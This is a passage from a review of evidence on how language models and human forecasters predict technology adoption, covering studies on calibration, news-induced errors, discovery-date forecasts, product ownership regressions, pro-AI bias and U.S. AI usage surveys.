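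In an older test, by contrast, all 12 models forecast science and technology less accurately than politics. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave the models 334 Metaculus questions from the summer of 2024, along with summaries of recent news. OpenAI's o3, the most accurate model overall, had a Brier score of 0.149 on science and technology and 0.120 on politics (lower is better). Science and technology was also the worst topic for professional forecasters, although they answered fewer than 20 questions on it. The technology questions may simply have been difficult for everyone.

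Lu also found that, across all topics, the models were well calibrated when they gave an event less than a 10% chance but overestimated the chances of events they rated as likely. GPT-4.1, for example, was close to perfectly calibrated up to about 70%, but above that, far fewer events happened than it predicted. If adoption forecasts follow the same pattern, a planner should be more suspicious when a model gives a product a 90% chance of success than when it gives a 5% chance. Lu doesn't show whether the pattern holds for technology questions alone.

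### When reading the news makes forecasts worse

Up-to-date news should help a model whose training ended months ago. It could also lead the model to predict adoption that is too fast, because a search for news about a new product will return a lot of launch coverage. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested the effect of news on 150 questions from prediction platforms, 25 on each of six topics. Four models answered yes or no, first without news and then with up to ten snippets from articles published before the question was posted.

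On technology, three of the four models got fewer answers right with the news:

| Model | Right without news | Right with news |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17 of 25 (68%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 25 (64%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 25 (72%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| GPT-5 | 17 of 25 (68%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |

Claude's accuracy fell by 16 percentage points, which is only four questions. Even if no other answers changed, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The drop in three models is slightly stronger evidence, but they answered the same questions and read the same kind of snippets, so a few misleading articles could have lowered accuracy in all three. News didn't harm forecasts in general. All four models did better with it on finance questions, where GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 40% to 68%.

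Karkar and Chopra describe two kinds of mistake that would be particularly damaging in adoption forecasts. They call the first "rumour overweighting". A model given no news correctly predicted, with 85% confidence, that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. It reversed its prediction after reading headlines that such tariffs were "likely". The headlines described tariffs the government might impose, but the forecast depended on whether it would impose them by the deadline.

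The second is recency bias, or giving recent news too much weight compared with longer-term patterns. A model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on 13 June, but switched its answer to yes after reading articles about record highs and analysts raising their targets.

Neither example is about technology, but the same mistakes could affect a forecast of home robot ownership. Like the tariff headlines, a company's promise to deliver robots next year describes a plan that may be delayed or never happen. A report that sales doubled last month resembles the articles about record highs. It sounds impressive but may concern only a few hundred robots.

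Both mistakes made the model expect an event that didn't happen. In the researchers' third example, a model wrongly predicted that an event wouldn't happen. It had correctly expected applications to MATS, an academic programme, to open in March, but changed its answer to no after news search results led it to misread the question as being about the Mid-America Trucking Show. News could similarly lead a model to take a question about humanoid "home robots" as one about vacuum cleaners.

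The overall results don't show whether the models wrongly answered "yes" more often than they wrongly answered "no". Accuracy counts only right and wrong answers, so Claude's four lost questions could be extra wrong yeses, extra wrong noes or a mixture. The study's Brier scores don't help, because the models seem to have used the confidence figure inconsistently. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news, yet its Brier score on them was 0.40, much worse than always answering 50%. The formula treats the figure as the probability of "yes", but when a model answers "no" with 85% confidence, the figure is usually the probability of "no".

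Researchers could test whether news causes fast-adoption bias by asking models for the probability of "yes" with and without news and comparing the signed errors. They could also vary the kind of news. If launch announcements raised the probabilities more than articles about sales or abandoned products lowered them, forecasters would have a reason to choose their sources carefully when predicting adoption. GPT-5's unchanged accuracy suggests that news may harm newer models' forecasts less, but GPT-5 was the only model of its generation in the test.

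### An AI forecaster that thought of adoption

Specialised forecasting systems can account for obstacles to adoption without a reminder. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried a system from the company FutureSearch. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and Alexander asked how likely Americans were to catch half as many colds by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of computing, the system put the chance at 7% and cited 212 sources.

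The system gave four main reasons. One began "Adoption is a wildcard", though Alexander's question hadn't mentioned adoption. The system expected few people to keep using a nasal spray to prevent a mild illness, and noted that fitting air-cleaning equipment to existing buildings is expensive. The other reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that the project had little time for drug trials and mass production, and that no one counts colds well enough to confirm the result. Product announcements tend to leave out this kind of reasoning about adoption, which treats developing an effective spray and getting people to use it as separate steps that can each fail.

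Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three could be wrong in the same way, and no one will know the outcome until 2040. A system can also name an obstacle without lowering its probability by the right amount. The example shows what a good AI forecaster can do with one question, but it doesn't measure the forecaster's bias. Alexander points out that there is much less evidence about how well these systems handle long-term questions than about their record on events such as elections.

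Forecasts about AI itself have even been too cautious. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical questions, before the end of the year. That estimate was too low, and he says these forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. The question was about AI's abilities, though, not its adoption.

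## What models predict about dates and ownership levels

Language models have also predicted that scientific discoveries would come later than they did. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models about 4,760 research results. Each model's forecasts were too late on average, by between 4.9 and 35.9 months. This is only weak evidence against the suspicion that models expect technology too soon, because a published discovery is closer to an invention than to adoption, and the way the researchers chose the results makes forecasts look later than they really are. A study of 65 consumer products does measure adoption, but its forecasts came from a statistical model that used ratings from language models.

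### How models dated discoveries

The test, called CUSP, covers events from January 2024 to March 2026. Most are findings from *Nature*, *Science* or *Cell*, and the rest are popular AI papers and record scores on AI benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote questions from each paper's abstract, and Grok-3 removed any that were vague or didn't match the abstract.

One finding, from December 2025, was that an experimental drug strengthened the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered four kinds of question about it:

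- Would a method achieve this by December 2025? It said no.
- Which of four approaches would achieve it? It chose the wrong one.
- How could researchers achieve it? It proposed a detailed way of designing such drugs.
- In what month would it happen? It said November 2029, almost four years late.

Across all the events, the models chose the right approach 43–79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but they did no better than chance on the yes-or-no questions. Those questions included altered claims, with a higher number or an extra condition, which the researchers counted as false. About 43% of the claims were true, so the signed error in the last column below is the share of "yes" answers minus 0.43:

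| Model | Average date error (months) | "Yes" to real findings | "Yes" to altered claims | Signed error, yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +4.9 | 93% | 91% | +0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | +9.5 | 64% | 60% | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.6 | 27% | 30% | −0.14 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +15.7 | 47% | 51% | +0.06 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +25.6 | 18% | 22% | −0.23 |
| GPT-4o | +35.9 | 19% | 23% | −0.21 |

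A positive date error means the model predicted dates that were too late, while a positive error on the yes-or-no questions means it predicted that too many events would happen. The date errors cover only events after each model's training cutoff. The other columns also include earlier events, which could be in the newer models' training data.

The yes-or-no answers show no consistent bias across models. Llama answered yes to almost everything, while GPT-4o and GPT-OSS usually answered no. Each model also answered yes about as often to the altered claims as to the real findings, so its general tendency to answer yes or no seems to have mattered more than the science. The labels may partly explain this. Grok-3 checked only that the abstract didn't support an altered claim, so the claim could still be true based on another paper's findings.

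Llama's answers are also inconsistent. It predicted that 93% of the real findings would happen by the month they appeared, but when it was asked for dates, half of its answers were at least four months late. Its forecasts seem to be too early when the question gives a deadline and too late when the model has to supply the date. If the same is true of adoption forecasts, "Will 10% of households own a home robot by 2031?" and "When will 10% of households own a home robot?" could produce errors in opposite directions.

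### Why the dates look so late

CUSP tests date forecasts only on findings that had appeared by March 2026. As an earlier section explained, leaving out events that had not yet happened makes forecasts look late. The effect is especially strong for GPT-5.4 because its training data ended in August 2025, leaving only seven months of later events. Its average forecast was August 2026, which was 9.5 months late, so the events happened around the start of November 2025 on average. If it had always forecast September 2025, the first month after its cutoff, it would have been only about two months early on average. But its forecasts could be years late, and a few very late dates can raise the average a lot.

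The models also had to give a date for findings that they may have predicted would probably never appear, and a model in that position will choose a distant month. When GPT-5.4 answered no on the opioid finding, its stated reason was that such an exact result was unlikely to appear by the deadline. That was a reasonable forecast, since most specific results that someone could describe in advance don't appear in any given month.

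The wording may also have pushed the dates later. The questions were about when a method "will be developed", even for findings already in a model's training data. DeepSeek R1 did worse on events before its training cutoff, with an average date score of 0.16, than on events after it, where it averaged 0.35. A score of 1 means the right month, and an error of ten months scores 0.37. The model may have treated the earlier events as still to come because of the wording.

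Llama's small date error overstates its forecasting skill, because many of its answers fell around the middle of 2025, close to the middle of the test period. Wu and colleagues found that answering every question with the events' average date would have scored better than any model. No forecaster could have known that average in advance, so the comparison mainly shows how useful it is to know that the events had already happened.

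### What more reading did

The models might have been late because they didn't know about recent research. To test this, the researchers gave them web search on 500 events, either unrestricted or limited to pages from before their training cutoffs. For events after the cutoff, the limited search raised the average date score from 0.24 to 0.31 for GPT-5.4, from 0.35 to 0.43 for DeepSeek R1 and from 0.27 to 0.28 for Claude. Only DeepSeek's gain was statistically significant. With unrestricted search, GPT-5.4 could look up the answers, and its score rose to 0.75.

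The restricted search had a more worrying effect on GPT-5.4's yes-or-no answers. With it, GPT-5.4 got 17 percentage points more of the real findings right but 16 points fewer of the altered claims. The search made the model answer yes more often without helping it tell true claims from false ones. DeepSeek R1 gained only 5 points on real findings and lost 1 on altered claims, while Claude gained 7 and lost 3. GPT-5.4's result comes from just 123 events and needs repeating, but it adds to the earlier concern that reading about a new gadget could inflate a model's forecast.

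### What CUSP says about a general bias

CUSP still provides some evidence against the strongest version of the suspicion, that models predict almost every advance is imminent. GPT-4o's average date was February 2028, more than four years after its training data ended. Even allowing for how the events were selected, a model that predicted most discoveries within months would not have given such a late average.

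It is much weaker evidence that models generally predict dates that are too late. CUSP includes one type of question whose answer nobody knew when it was asked. In April 2026, when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents use a computer, was 79.6%, the researchers asked six models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of them had predicted. But the question could have taken years to resolve, and it could be scored this soon only because the event came quickly, so this example has the selection problem too.

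The researchers also compared GPT-4o with people on 100 AI events, giving both the same background material. The people got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and scored 0.65 on dates, compared with 0.54. This suggests that some of GPT-4o's errors were avoidable. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and the people answered after many of the events had happened. They were told to skip any they recognised, but they may have half-remembered others. The researchers don't report whether the people's dates were early or late.

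Models can also misjudge when a technology became usable. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) tested whether GPT-4.1 knew which events were possible under which American presidents. The model wrongly ruled out photography under Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore, although photography was available by the 1840s. It also seems to have wrongly allowed photography under John Quincy Adams, whose presidency ended ten years before practical photography began. These few mistakes are in both directions, and they concern when a technology became available, which is weak evidence of how many people used it.

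### From discoveries to patents

Patents are closer to practical use than research papers are. In *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?*, Tao, Thelwall and colleagues (2026) had three models score 107,615 biotechnology papers from 1980–2015, then compared the scores with how often patents cited each paper. The scores that best matched patent citations came from asking GPT-5-mini to rate a paper's likely impact ten years after publication from 0 to 100. High-scoring papers were far more likely than randomly chosen ones to be among those most cited by patents.

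The study can't show whether the model overestimated impact overall, because a score of 60 doesn't correspond to any particular number of citations. Papers from some sources, such as the *Chinese Bulletin of Life Sciences*, had average scores above 40 but almost no patent citations, perhaps because the model treated technical language as a sign of usefulness. Papers in the *Annual Review of Biochemistry* showed the opposite pattern, with relatively low scores but many citations. Tao and colleagues note that a high score with few citations could mean that the model overestimated the paper or that nobody had yet used a good idea. The model's training data may also have included information about which papers became important.

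### Who owns air fryers and self-tying shoes

Vartanova and colleagues, whose forecast for the 1X home robot appeared in the first section, measured adoption directly. In 2022, they asked 678 American adults which of 65 products someone in their household owned, and in 2025 they asked 683 adults the same question. The products had reached the market between 2002 and 2018. They included successes such as air fryers, which 53% of households owned in 2022, and failures such as self-tying shoes, which 0.3% owned. Only 28 of the 65 products had reached 10% ownership in 2022, fewer than lists of famous successes would suggest.

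The researchers also had people rate how useful, enjoyable and easy to use each product was, and how much other people's opinions influenced its use. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 later gave their own ratings. A regression then estimated how the ratings and the product's age related to ownership. With Opus's ratings, for example, a product rated one standard deviation easier to use had roughly double the odds of being owned. That difference would raise a forecast of 10% household ownership to about 18%.

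To test the forecasts, the researchers left out one product at a time, fitted the regression to the other 64 and predicted ownership of the missing one. They also tried to predict how much ownership changed between 2022 and 2025, this time giving the regression the 2022 figure as well. These are the average errors, ignoring direction:

| Information used | Error in ownership (percentage points) | Error in 2022–2025 change (percentage points) |
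|---|---|---|
| Product age only | 14.4 | 2.56 |
| Age and human ratings | 12.0 | 2.55 |
| Age and GPT-5.5's ratings | 7.5 | 2.61 |
| Age and Opus 4.7's ratings | 7.1 | 2.59 |

The models' ratings halved the error in predicting how many people owned a product, but none of the ratings meaningfully improved predictions of how ownership would change. Three years may have been too short for a fair test, because ownership of most products barely changed. For some products, it changed in a direction that launch publicity wouldn't suggest. Smart speaker ownership, for instance, fell from 39% to 34%, although sampling error could explain some of the drop.

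An average error of 7 points is also large when half of the products had ownership of 8.4% or less. The ratings can separate likely hits from likely flops, but they aren't precise enough for a planner who needs to know whether 2% or 6% of households will buy something.

These results can't show whether the language models overestimate how fast technologies are adopted. The table gives the size of the errors but not whether the forecasts were too high or too low, and the regression would remove any bias that affected every product equally. If Opus rated every product one point too useful, the regression would still fit the ratings to actual ownership and produce the same forecasts. To find out whether Opus overestimates adoption, researchers would have to ask it for ownership percentages directly.

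### Did the models already know which products had succeeded?

Opus and GPT-5.5 gave their ratings in 2026, when it was well known that air fryers had succeeded and self-tying shoes hadn't. The survey's ownership figures had never been published, so the models couldn't have memorized them, but their general knowledge could have influenced the ratings.

To test whether information about sales had affected the ratings, the researchers compared older and newer versions of both models on 16 products launched in 2024 and early 2025. If it had, the newer versions should have rated the successes higher and the failures lower than the older versions did. They didn't, but the check was weak. Only a few of the products had a clear success or failure that could have appeared in the newer versions' training data. Ratings also changed between versions for products that were well covered in the training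 data of both, which would make a small effect hard to see. The check couldn't cover the 65 products in the main test, because even the older versions' training data showed how those had turned out.

The rating of other people's influence looks particularly suspicious. It was meant to measure social pressure, but Opus's ratings had almost no correlation with the human ones (0.03). They correlated strongly with ownership (0.67, compared with 0.38 for the human ratings). Vartanova and colleagues suggest that the models rated how widespread a product was instead. If so, the regression was partly predicting ownership from information the models already had about ownership, which wouldn't exist for a product that nobody had bought yet.

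In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), leading models predicted the results of new ventures better than experienced managers and investors did, before anyone knew the results. This makes it more plausible that the models' product ratings contain real insight. But the study is evidence about how well models pick ventures, and it doesn't show whether they expected too much success overall.

A better test of the ownership method will be possible in 2027. The researchers used it to predict ownership of 11 products launched in 2025 and 2026. For an ultrasonic kitchen knife, predicted ownership is 5.61% with Opus's ratings and 7.90% with GPT-5.5's. For a wristband that listens all day and remembers conversations, the predictions are 0.58% and 1.38%.

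The forecasts for the knife look too high. If the survey panel were typical of the country, 5.61% would mean that more than seven million American households owned one within about two years of its launch. Self-heating mugs had been on sale for five years before they reached 6.5% in the same survey. But even if the 2027 figures prove far too high, the language models might not be the cause. Every product in the original data had been on sale for about four years or more, so the regression had no data on how few people own a product in its first two years.

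## What models and people predict about the spread of AI

Language models may treat AI differently from air fryers and kitchen knives because they have learned from so much recent writing about AI. Researchers have found that models favour AI over similar fields when they give advice or estimate figures, but have not yet checked whether models overestimate how many people will use it. Some human forecasts of AI use can now be compared with outcomes. Forecasters' accuracy varies depending on whether the question is about what AI can do, how much people use it or what effects it has.

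### How models rate AI jobs and courses

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) gave 11 models three tasks. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none could search the web.

The first task was a set of 100 questions about investments, study, careers and start-ups, such as "What are the top 5 skills to learn right now?" AI appeared in 75% of the models' lists, and usually came first when it did. It was in 99% of the lists about start-ups but only 41% of those about investments. Nobody can say how often AI should appear, so this result isn't evidence of an error. Asking for the best options "right now" also encourages fashionable answers.

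In the second task, the models estimated salaries for 2,004 jobs listed in American visa applications. Half of the jobs had AI titles, and the researchers matched them with other jobs in the same occupation, industry, state, year and pay level. On average, the models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% and the others by 3.5%. The researchers then swapped the titles in 495 matched pairs, leaving every other detail the same. An AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2%, but the recorded salaries in those pairs were only 2.7% higher for AI jobs.

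The recorded salaries are a weak benchmark, though. They are "prevailing wages", the standard rates for an occupation, area and level, and an employer may pay more. Because the researchers matched jobs on nearly the same characteristics, the records would hardly show a real premium for AI skills. The models may therefore have overestimated AI salaries by less than the researchers measured. Even so, swapping only the title changed the models' estimates.

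The third task comes closest to estimating adoption. The models estimated how many degrees and certificates American college programmes awarded in a given year between 2022 and 2024. Half of the 608 records were for AI programmes and half were for matched programmes in neighbouring subjects such as computer science and cybersecurity. Each model saw a description of the programme and college, along with the previous year's number of awards if there was one. About a third of the programmes had awarded nothing, so the researchers measured error as

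ln[(1 + estimate) / (1 + actual number)]

which works even when the actual number is zero. The ratio inside the brackets was 28% higher for AI programmes than for the others, with a 95% interval of 13% to 46%. If an AI programme and a computer science programme had each awarded nine degrees, a model that was right about computer science would typically have estimated about 12 for AI.

All 11 models favoured AI, but by very different amounts. The gap was 7% for one of the Qwen models and 92% for Claude Sonnet 5, and for five models it could have been due to chance. The gap fell to 15% among programmes with a record from the previous year. That implies a gap of very roughly 85% among the 146 records without one, so the models seem to have favoured AI most when they had no earlier figure to start from. Forecasters also lack an earlier figure when a product has only just launched.

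This task resembles estimating adoption because the models had to judge how many people had taken up something fairly new, often from the previous year's total. But it isn't a forecast of diffusion, because the colleges had awarded the degrees before these models came out. The number of graduates also depends partly on how many places colleges offer, and most people who use AI will never take a degree in it. The 28% figure compares two errors, so it would be the same if the models had underestimated both kinds of programme and the computing ones by more. The other two tasks have less to do with adoption, since in one the models made recommendations without predicting a quantity, and in the other they estimated salaries, which are prices.

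### The missing test

No published study appears to have scored language models' forecasts of AI adoption against actual adoption. The closest is *RehearsalBench* (2026), in which models predicted the effects of changes to a simulated customer-service operation. In the simulation, AI assistance cut handling time by 8.6 seconds, while the models' forecasts of the saving ranged from 9.0 to 12.6 seconds. The models also expected that an AI voice agent would increase repeat contacts by about 0.5 percentage points, roughly five times the simulated effect.

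The second error made AI look worse than it was in the simulation. The models also overestimated the benefit of offering callbacks, which don't require AI, by 5.5 to 27 times. They seem to have overestimated the effect of changes in general, possibly because they could ask for vendors' figures, which overstated the true effects by up to about six times. The "true" effects were only the simulator's output, so the results don't show how accurate the models would be about a real company.

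*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) uses real outcomes to compare forecasts by GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 1,459 questions from 36 economics papers. The questions are about the effects economists measured in their studies, not about how widely a technology spread.

Researchers could easily test models' adoption forecasts directly, because a survey measures American AI use every quarter. They could ask several models today to predict the figures for 2027 and 2028. The question would need to include the latest result, since a model's training data may be a year or more out of date. Until someone does this, the record of human forecasts is the best available guide to how forecasts about AI go wrong. It is also relevant to models, which are trained on many of these forecasts.

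### Forecasts of what AI can do

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the average probabilities they gave to the results that AI went on to achieve:

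| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results came from the same wave of progress in language models, so the mistakes are not independent. The results also concern AI's capability, and people could have forecast its use well even if they got all four wrong.

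The same forecasters were far too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million, or 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. The amount of carbon dioxide captured is a closer measure of adoption than any of the AI results, because it reflects how much people use the technology. General optimism or pessimism about technology can't explain both these errors and the ones about AI.

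Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers when the institute reported these results. Individual forecasters did no better on those 38 than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the existing trend.

More recent forecasts of AI's abilities have been closer. Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the AI Digest in which 421 people predicted AI's test results for the end of 2025. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), and on a test of machine-learning research. It was too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62%, 82%), and OSWorld, a test of computer use (60%, 72.6%), and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (88%, 80.9%).

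A survey of experts has still fallen behind events, however. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists who have answered forecasting questions regularly since June 2025. The researchers ask superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. (A commenter on the post pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15.)

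In spring 2026, the median expert on the panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

### How many people use AI

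Use is harder to pin down than a test score. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, put the share of Americans aged 18–64 who use generative AI at 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024. The same survey supplied the figures for workers and hours in St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* For firms, TechInformed reports the results of two other surveys that the Federal Reserve compared. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* covers a Gallup poll. All of these measure adoption itself, but in different ways:

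| Measure (United States) | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Labour force at firms that have adopted AI | Late 2025 | 78% |
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI for any purpose | Spring 2026 | 62% |
| Employees who use AI at work at all (Gallup) | February 2026 | 50% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | May 2026 | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | Spring 2026 | 39% |
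| Employees who use AI at work daily or weekly (Gallup) | February 2026 | 28% |
| Firms that use AI (Census Bureau) | End of 2025 | 18% |
| Work hours in which people use generative AI | Spring 2026 | 6% |

A forecast that half of workers would be using AI by early 2026 would be right according to one row of the table and badly wrong according to another. Even the two measures of weekly use differ by 11 percentage points. The share of firms is low partly because the Census Bureau counts a small shop and a large bank as one firm each, while the 78% figure counts their workers. A stricter definition also lowers the figure for large companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) used its own scoring rules and found that adoption among America's biggest listed companies had more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022, growing much faster in the technology sector than elsewhere.

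Use is also spread thinly. The St. Louis Fed article reports that more than 80% of occupations have an AI adoption rate of at least 20% among workers, but fewer than 3% of job tasks have a rate of at least 50%. What AI can do only partly predicts where people use it. Some "exposure" scores, which rate how well AI could do the work in each occupation, explain about half of the differences in adoption. They predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 17% do, probably because of privacy rules and the cost of mistakes. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% use it, about twice the predicted rate.

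### Expert forecasts of AI use

We can already check one adoption forecast from Murphy and colleagues' panel. According to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, the experts' median forecasts were that generative AI would assist 4% of American work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. AI CERTs reports that the survey's figure had reached 5.7% by August 2025, so the 2025 forecast was about 1.7 percentage points too low.

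However, Murphy and colleagues explain that the questionnaire gave the experts a baseline of 2% for late 2024, which the survey's economists later revised to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts therefore expected the share to double in about a year. From the corrected baseline, it grew by about 40% between November 2024 and August 2025. The experts underestimated the level of use and probably overestimated its growth. Anyone who scores a model's adoption forecasts could run into the same problem if the question contains an outdated figure.

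It is too early to say whether 18% in 2030 is too high. The share was 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. Extending the growth since November 2024 in a straight line gives 12–13% in 2030, while a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% gives 19–21%. But growth seems to have slowed since August 2025, and a logistic curve fitted only to the period since then gives about 11%. Either the panel's experts or the public, whose median forecast was 10%, could still turn out to be right. The measurements are also rough. The revised range for late 2024, 1.6% to 6.6%, is wider than all the growth recorded since.

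The panel also forecast the spread of self-driving cars, which companies have to build and get permission to operate. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that self-driving cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024, and that the median expert expected 20% by the end of 2030. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that implies a growth rate (r) of about 0.75 per year, twice the rate at which cars replaced horses. The public's forecast of 12% implies about 0.65. Both forecasts would look too fast compared with the historical record, although it is much easier for a passenger to take a different taxi than it was for an owner to replace a horse with a car.

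### When early growth levelled off

Rapid early growth in the use of AI hasn't always continued. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated statistically how much of the text in several kinds of document came from language models. In complaints to the American consumer finance regulator, the share rose from 1.5% before ChatGPT (the method's false-positive rate) to 15.3% in August 2023, but was only 17.7% a year later. On one press-release service, it peaked at 24.3% in December 2023 and was 23.8% in September 2024. In United Nations press releases, it rose from 3.1% to 10.1% within 2023, then took another year to reach 13.7%.

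Extending the growth of early 2023 by even one year would have overestimated the share of complaints and press releases written by AI. The levelling off might not be entirely real. Liang and colleagues point out that newer models may write text that is harder to detect, and that people may have become better at disguising it. The study also measures the share of text rather than the share of people, and it ends in September 2024. Surveys since then have recorded more people using AI every quarter. One possible explanation for both findings is that most people who wanted help with complaints or press releases had found it by late 2023, while others kept discovering different uses.

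### Spending and time saved

Revenue falls between use and economic effect as a measure, because it shows what customers are willing to pay. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together earn $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they reached an annual rate of $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, while the rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct figure would still have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

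Half of these people expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were not inclined to dismiss AI. They did overestimate how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when only about 0.6% did. Higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean more users, since existing customers may have spent more.

The newest regularly published figure on AI's effects on work is the time workers say they save. Generative AI saved 2.2% of all work hours by the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.6%, according to FRED Blog. The quarterly series from Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, shows that most of the rise came between early 2025 and early 2026. In a 40-hour week, 2.2% is about 53 minutes per worker, averaged over users and non-users. People use AI in 6.3% of work hours, so they save roughly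 one hour for every three hours of AI-assisted work.

We can't be confident that AI caused all of that saving. Workers have to guess how long a task would have taken without it, and the survey has no comparison group to check their guesses. Saved time also adds to output only if people use it productively. AI CERTs reports that the survey's economists used earlier answers to estimate a 1.3% gain in productivity, but that estimate relies on the same kind of guesses. The Danish study described earlier, which compared users with similar non-users, found no clear change in recorded hours or earnings. Both results could be right if workers finished some tasks sooner and then spent the saved time on others.

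Most forecasts of larger effects can't be checked yet. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the panel's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, while some industry leaders predicted overall unemployment of at least 10–20%. Even an accurate employment forecast wouldn't show that the forecaster was right about AI, because interest rates, recessions and hiring after the pandemic also affect the number of office jobs.

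### Why slowing every forecast would have failed

A planner who marked down every prediction about technology, or assumed that every new product would spread at a historical rate, would have made a worse error about chatbots than the one they were trying to avoid.

Suppose that 1% of American adults were using generative AI when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. If use had then grown at r = 0.37, the rate at which cars replaced horses, it would have reached about 2% by August 2024, but the survey found 45%. Getting from 1% to 45% in that time takes an r of about 2.5 per year, nearly seven times as high. The 1% is a guess, but even a start of 5% would require an r of about 1.6.

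There were good reasons to expect chatbots to spread faster than most earlier technologies. They cost nothing to try and ran on phones and computers that people already had, so adoption didn't have to wait for new equipment or rebuilt factories. A forecaster who knew only that past technologies took decades, on average, to be adopted would not have expected chatbots to spread faster.

But the opposite rule, assuming that early growth would continue, would have failed soon afterwards. At r = 2.5, use would have risen from 45% in August 2024 to about 98% by spring 2026. It reached 62%, an r of only 0.4. Forecasts for the same technology and population would have been far too low if made in 2022 at historical rates and far too high if made in 2024 by extending the recent trend.

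Halving every forecast would have done no better. It would have lowered the revenue forecast from $16 billion, already about half of the outcome, to $8 billion, and the panel's forecast from 4% of work hours to 2%, when the actual figure was nearly 6%. Halving would have improved the carbon capture forecasts, but they would still have been at least 16 times too high.

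## Correcting a forecast with base rates and prompts

Halving every forecast fails because some products do spread quickly, so a correction should use a base rate, meaning what happened to similar products. The easiest way to use one is to tell the model to think of it before answering. In tests on general forecasting questions, this instruction helped slightly at best, and no one appears to have tested it separately on adoption forecasts. A base rate calculated from data should work better, although the evidence for that is indirect.

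### Thirty-eight ways of asking

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model answered 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench that resolved in December 2024, after its training data ended. The control prompt only asked for a probability. The other 37 added something, such as an instruction to reason step by step or the promise of a tip.

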